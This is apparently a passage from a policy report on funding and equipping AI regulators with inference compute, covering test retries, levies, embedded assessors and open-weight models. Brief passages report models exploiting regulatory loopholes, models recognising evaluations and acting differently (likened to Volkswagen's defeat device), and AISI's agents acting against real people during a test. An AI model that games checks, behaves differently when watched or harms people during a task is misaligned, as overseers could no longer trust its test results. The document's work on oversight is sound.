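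One remedy is a second test that the developer hasn't seen. After 100 attempts at the public test, a developer whose versions are all dangerous has a 63 percent chance of at least one pass. If the version that passed then takes a hidden test with the same 1 percent error rate, the chance of passing both falls to 0.6 percent, assuming the two tests' errors are unrelated. The agency must allow only one attempt at the hidden test, because ten attempts with different versions would raise the chance of a false pass on it to about 10 percent. Using new questions each time prevents a developer from tuning its model to the old ones, but it doesn't prevent lucky passes.

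The agency therefore has to limit the number of attempts, require the developer to disclose them all, or use a more accurate test. Disclosure matters because a pass means much less if 99 failures came before it. If the agency allows 100 attempts and wants to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 1 percent, the test can wrongly clear only one dangerous model in 10,000. By the sampling formula, confirming such a low error rate would take about 30,000 known dangerous cases. Hidden tests are more practical, but the agency has to keep writing new ones, and if it runs them on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions.

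### What regulators control

Automation arguably helps the people who defend rules more than those who look for ways around them. A regulator decides what developers have to file and what counts as passing, and it can spend months searching a draft rule for loopholes before the rule takes effect. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues found that models trained to score well under old regulations rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that lawmakers later closed, though in their simulations closing one loophole led the models to subtler ones. O'Keefe and Frazier add that AI could help regulators draft many versions of a rule and analyze companies' detailed comments on each.

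The regulator's advantage of going first doesn't last. Once a rule is public, developers can search it for gaps for as long as it is in force, using better models than the regulator had when it wrote the rule, and they need to find only one. Closing that gap may require new legislation, so the regulator's advantage is larger if it can change technical details, such as test questions and reporting forms, without going back to the legislature.

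Controlling the form of filings is probably more useful day to day. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) suggests that professional regulators set word limits for initial complaints and then ask for more detail where they need it. An AI agency could likewise require a standard table with the model version, the test, the token budget, the number of attempts and every result. Software could then compare filings from all five frontier developers in seconds, and staff could concentrate on unusual entries.

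A limit on the number of filings, like NIH's, suits applications because the applicant is the one harmed if something is left out. The same limit on incident notices could keep an agency from learning of a serious incident. The agency would do better to accept any number of notices in a standard format, have AI agents sort them, and have staff read the worst cases along with a random sample.

An agency could measure whether automated compliance helps or hurts it overall by recording the staff time each filing takes, including follow-up, and comparing the fall in that time with the growth in filings. By this measure, the US patent office seems to be keeping up, while curl's maintainers fell behind. For models that keep changing, the agency would compare how long its reviews take with the time between important changes. It also can't interpret a passing result without knowing how many attempts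 came before it, which only the developer knows unless the law requires disclosure.

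## Ways to give regulators more compute

Standard forms and limits on test attempts reduce the analysis an agency has to do, but it still needs inference compute for the rest. Taxpayers or developers can pay for this compute. The agency can also have developers run its tests, share work with agencies abroad, or switch to cheaper models. These arrangements differ in how much compute they provide and who can withdraw it.

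### Public computing time

Britain has promised AISI a share of its public supercomputers. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets out a plan to expand the AI Research Resource, a national pool of AI chips, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. (An exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second.) Most users have to apply for time on these machines, but AISI gets its own allocation and decides what to run.

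The promise doesn't include a figure, so its value can only be guessed. The government expected to be investing over £300 million a year in the resource by 2029. If AISI got 5 percent of that, its share would be £15 million, or about $20 million, a thirtieth of the $600 million of inference that 1,000 OpenAI researchers use in a year. But the $600 million is based on list prices, and an agency using public chips pays only what the chips cost to buy and run. If list prices are three times cost, the gap in tokens would be closer to ten to one.

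Even if the expansion goes to plan, it may not keep up with developers. Twentyfold growth in five years is about 82 percent a year, while the world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in one year. AISI would need a rising share of the national pool to keep pace, and other users want the same chips. When the UK government published the roadmap, it said its existing research machines were routinely oversubscribed.

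Public computing time is the best of these arrangements for an agency's independence because no developer can withdraw it. But a government can, and the one that published the roadmap left office in 2026. The roadmap is a policy paper, so it doesn't bind later governments.

Public supercomputers also don't give regulators access to closed frontier models. Developers rarely let anyone else hold the weights, so AISI usually has to test these models on the developer's servers and either pay for the tokens or get them free. The supercomputers are more useful for training small experimental models and running models with public weights.

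The United States and the EU have public machines too, but neither seems to reserve a share for its AI agency. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, gives computing time to researchers and teachers. The EU's supercomputers, which it runs with member states through the EuroHPC partnership, mainly serve scientists and companies.

### Free tokens from developers

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are to give their evaluation teams engineering support and enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. They are also to bring in independent outside evaluators in many cases, and to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with few safeguards.

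The code requires these resources to be "adequate", which could mean almost anything. On the earlier estimates for GPT-5.6 Terra, 475 runs of a hacking test cost $3,600 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run and $713,000 with a limit of 500 million. A developer could defend either limit as adequate. The AI Office could clarify what counts as adequate by setting a token budget for each kind of test. The code's duties also concern people who evaluate models for the developer or study them independently, so they don't give the AI Office its own computing budget.

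Free tokens from developers already support much of the existing outside testing. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. Donating tokens costs a developer less than their list price. If serving a model costs a third of its list price, giving away $6 million of tokens costs the developer $2 million, or less if it has idle chips.

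An agency that uses free tokens from a developer depends on that developer in three ways. The developer can stop providing the tokens. It can often see the agency's prompts, and so learn what the agency is testing. And the agency can't easily use the tokens to examine other developers, because using Anthropic's models to read OpenAI's confidential logs, for example, would send those logs to a competitor's servers. Discounted tokens have the same drawbacks, though an agency that pays something has a contract to rely on.

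### Levies, and whether to index them

Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and these now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. The law sets the fees, so a company that dislikes a decision can't reduce them. The FDA can collect them only if Congress also maintains a minimum level of public funding, which makes it harder for legislators to replace public money with fees. In exchange for the fees, the FDA accepted target dates for its reviews. AI developers would probably ask for target dates too, and an agency short of staff would then have money to run AI analysis but less time to use the results.

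An AI levy could take a percentage of what developers spend on compute. The choice of what to tax matters more than the choice between 0.1 percent and 1 percent:

| What the levy applies to | Yearly amount | Levy of 0.1% | Levy of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference by 1,000 researchers, at October's rate | $600 million | $0.6 million | $6 million |
| All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | about $40 billion | $40 million | $400 million |

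If AISI spends a tenth of its budget on inference, an extra $6 million would cut the developer's lead from 67 to 1 to about 40 to 1. On the same assumption, the lead over CAISI would fall from 600 to 1 to 86 to 1. A levy of $0.6 million would hardly narrow the gap for AISI. With the broader base, even the lower rate would raise an amount equal to nearly half of AISI's total budget from a single company.

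A levy on internal inference would also be harder to collect. Only the developer meters it, and a developer could reasonably value its own tokens at cost, which would reduce the $6 million to $2 million if cost is a third of list price. It could also relabel research inference as something else. A tax authority could check a company's total compute spending against its accounts and its suppliers' invoices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can't share publicly, so a levy would probably need confidential returns, as ordinary taxes do.

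A legislature has to choose between a fixed grant and one that rises with developers' spending. Suppose both grants start at $6 million and the inference used by the 1,000 researchers triples every year, the same rate at which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute spending is growing.

| | Developer's inference | Developer's lead with a fixed grant of $6 million | Grant indexed at 1% | Developer's lead with the indexed grant |
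|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $600 million | 100 to 1 | $6 million | 100 to 1 |
| After one year | $1.8 billion | 300 to 1 | $18 million | 100 to 1 |
| After two years | $5.4 billion | 900 to 1 | $54 million | 100 to 1 |
| After three years | $16.2 billion | 2,700 to 1 | $162 million | 100 to 1 |

The fixed grant is better than it appears in the table. If the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold a year, $6 million will buy 125 times as much document reading after three years as it does now. An agency with a fixed workload could manage well on that. Indexing is worth its higher cost when the agency has to compete with the developer.

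An indexed grant keeps the ratio constant only if the agency gets the money promptly. If this year's grant is based on last year's spending, and spending triples in a year, a lead meant to be 100 to 1 becomes 300 to 1. Quarterly assessment would reduce it to about 132 to 1. During the spring and summer of 2026, when use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, even a quarterly assessment would have been badly out of date.

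Under indexing, a developer that cut its spending would also cut the agency's income, perhaps in the middle of an investigation. A fixed minimum with an indexed amount on top would avoid this. A government could also index tokens instead of money, entitling the agency to one token for every hundred that the developer's researchers use. Nobody would have to agree on a price, and the agency could use each new model as soon as the developer's own staff did. But this arrangement would have all the drawbacks of free access.

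### Tests that developers run for the regulator

An agency can avoid most of the expense by writing a test and having the developer run it. The $713,000 hacking test might cost OpenAI only a third as much to run. To get a capability curve, the agency would specify the model version, the prompts, the tools and a high token limit, and require the developer to record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. One set of long runs would then give the success rate at every token budget up to that limit.

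Such a report would have shown that the small token budget in the earlier ten-hour threshold example made the model look less capable than it was. It would also show whether the curve was still rising at the last point.

The arrangement closes the compute gap for this one test, but the agency then has to trust the developer's results, though it can repeat some of the runs to check them. A developer that wants to look safe will understate what its model can do, so the agency should concentrate on tasks the developer says the model failed. If the model solves a task half the time but the developer reports that it never does, the agency has a seven in eight chance of discovering this with three repeats, at a cost of up to $4,500. If the developer ran everything honestly but used poor prompts, the agency can detect this only by trying better prompts itself.

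Car makers in the United States test fuel economy this way. They run the official procedure in their own laboratories, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeats a minority of the tests. But Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the official emissions test and cut emissions only while it was running. Regulators learned of this after independent researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

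AI models may do something similar without anyone at the developer intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of evaluation affects their behavior. If a model can recognize the agency's test, running the test with more compute won't help. The agency also needs evidence from ordinary use, and getting it usually requires having someone inside the company.

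### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic started in October with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The main terms differ quite a lot:

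| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Who provides the means | Anthropic supplies equipment and tools | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | OpenAI pays for compute |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

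An assessor inside a company can in principle use as much inference as the company's own staff. If six assessors each used $2,400 of inference a day, as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, they would use $3.6 million a year at list price, or 0.6 percent of what 1,000 researchers would use at the same rate. But the developer still decides how much assessors can use. METR's team had to ask OpenAI for a higher token limit to investigate the Hugging Face hack.

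The developer can also control access to evidence. Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are useful, but they still leave the public without results on internal-only models, where the developer's lead over everyone else is greatest.

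OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

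Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's part looks more like an audit. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.

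Control over publication may matter more than control over compute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a safety claim was wrong. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories for redaction. When it redacted most of the best evidence from METR's report on research acceleration, METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for how strong it is.

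Funding is a further complication, because Anthropic will directly fund the work of the consulting firm Accenture, which it has also hired as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice AISI's budget. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. It aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support and fund embedded evaluators.

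None of these assessors is a public body. A government could send its own staff on similar terms, but with a legal right to stay and to use a stated amount of the developer's compute. It would have most of the advantages of working inside the company, and the developer couldn't end the arrangement after an unfavorable report.

### Sharing work among institutes

Agencies in different countries can share tests, results or computing time. Suppose ten agencies each have the $30,000 from the opening example, enough for 1,000 runs, and are looking for a fault that appears once in 5,000 runs. Each agency alone has an 18 percent chance of finding it. Together they can make 10,000 runs, and the chance rises to 86 percent. They have to share what they find and use different prompts, because repeating one unsuccessful approach ten times adds little.

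Agencies can save money on work of a fixed size by sharing results. Ten agencies that need the same $713,000 hacking test would spend $7.1 million in total if each ran it. If one runs it and the others trust the result, they save $6.4 million, which they could spend on testing capabilities that nobody has tested.

National institutes already share some software and testing. Several, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This makes it easier for one agency to repeat another's test, though a bug in Inspect could also skew all their results at once. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI have also jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. One of their tests measured how far the model got toward exploiting each of 41 real flaws in Chrome's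 JavaScript engine.

Kimi K3 was probably an easy case, because both governments wanted to know what a leading Chinese model could do. Sharing is harder when the developer is American and has made a separate confidential agreement with each agency. In September, the White House asked developers to hold back new models from AISI, which showed that a government can shut out even a close ally. Secret test questions are also more likely to leak when ten agencies hold them.

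Pooling compute among institutes like AISI costs taxpayers almost nothing and doesn't depend on developers' money. But there are only about a dozen such institutes, and most are small. Even if twelve institutes each had AISI's budget and spent a tenth of it on inference, they would spend $107 million in total, and 1,000 OpenAI researchers would use almost six times as much.

### Open-weight models on public hardware

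Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. An agency that ran one on publicly owned chips could automate its analysis with a model that no developer could monitor, change or withdraw. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that these models can run privately, without sending data back to their makers, and stay the same for as long as the user wants.

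At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The agency with $30,000 could therefore afford about 350 runs with Opus or 25,000 with DeepSeek, a roughly 70-fold difference that is close to the original hundredfold difference in budgets.

A token from a weaker model is less useful. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. On the simulated network, however, DeepSeek did worse than an older and cheaper Anthropic model, so its low price didn't help with the harder work. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then got stuck.

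Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the kind of work and on the date:

- In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in April.
- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure.
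- Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on a general index of benchmarks. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

All of these compare open models with publicly available closed models. Developers have stronger models internally, so an agency that relied on open weights would be further behind the developer's analysts than these comparisons show.

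A few months' lag is tolerable for work such as reading incident reports and sorting transcripts, where a cheaper model is often good enough. Better software around the model can also make up some of the difference. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had a better harness, meaning the tools and instructions that turn a model into an agent.

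An open model is also useful as a second reviewer of a developer's agents, because it is less likely than the developer's own model to miss the same problems the agents miss. A cautious agency could have both models review the same sample, then closely examine the cases where they disagree.

Many leading open models are Chinese, and some governments won't want to use one to analyze an American company's confidential files, even on a machine with no outside connection. They could choose an American model and accept a longer lag behind the frontier. Either way, the agency needs the developer's servers to test a closed model.

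### Capture, cost and state power

An agency that depends on the firms it oversees for money, information or future jobs may start to adopt their views, which economists call regulatory capture. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. To its credit, METR discloses the social ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

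Firms that fund a regulator can capture it even when it has legal authority. The US Office of Thrift Supervision had examiners, legal powers and fees set by law. A Senate investigation found that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue, and that the office had been lenient with the bank before the bank failed in 2008. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. If five developers paid equal levies, each would supply 20 percent of the total. A government can reduce the agency's dependence on these firms by paying the levy into its general budget and setting the agency's funding separately, but the agency then has to compete with hospitals and schools for money.

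Cost is a fair objection to only some of these arrangements. AISI's whole budget of £66 million comes to about £1 a year for each person in Britain, so doubling it would be easy to afford. Keeping up with a developer whose spending triples every year would not be, because the budget would reach almost £1.8 billion in three years. Taxpayers could reasonably fund an agency to answer a fixed set of questions, with a levy on the companies covering any part of the budget indexed to developers' spending.

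Another worry is that an agency with enough compute and access to match a frontier developer would give the state too much power. It would hold models with their safeguards switched off and detailed knowledge of how to use them for hacking. A government could also delay a company's release for political reasons and call the delay a safety review. An agency could also do harm without meaning to. During a test in July, AISI's agents acted against real people and organizations.

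In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes a system that would leave less of this work to the state. Governments would authorize and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A government would find it harder to turn several private bodies against a company than to turn one agency against it. But the private bodies would need inference compute just as an agency does, and they would have a reason to be lenient if developers both chose and paid them.

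Concerns about state power mostly involve legal powers and access, which a government can limit separately from compute. AISI, for example, can't block a release no matter how many tokens it has. Extra compute for reading logs with an open-weight model gives a government little to abuse, unlike a standing right to use an unreleased model without safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, in which evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or nobody acts on their findings. A legislature could guard against both risks by giving an agency generous compute for analysis, granting it access to unreleased models only for named tests, and requiring it to publish how it uses the compute and the access.
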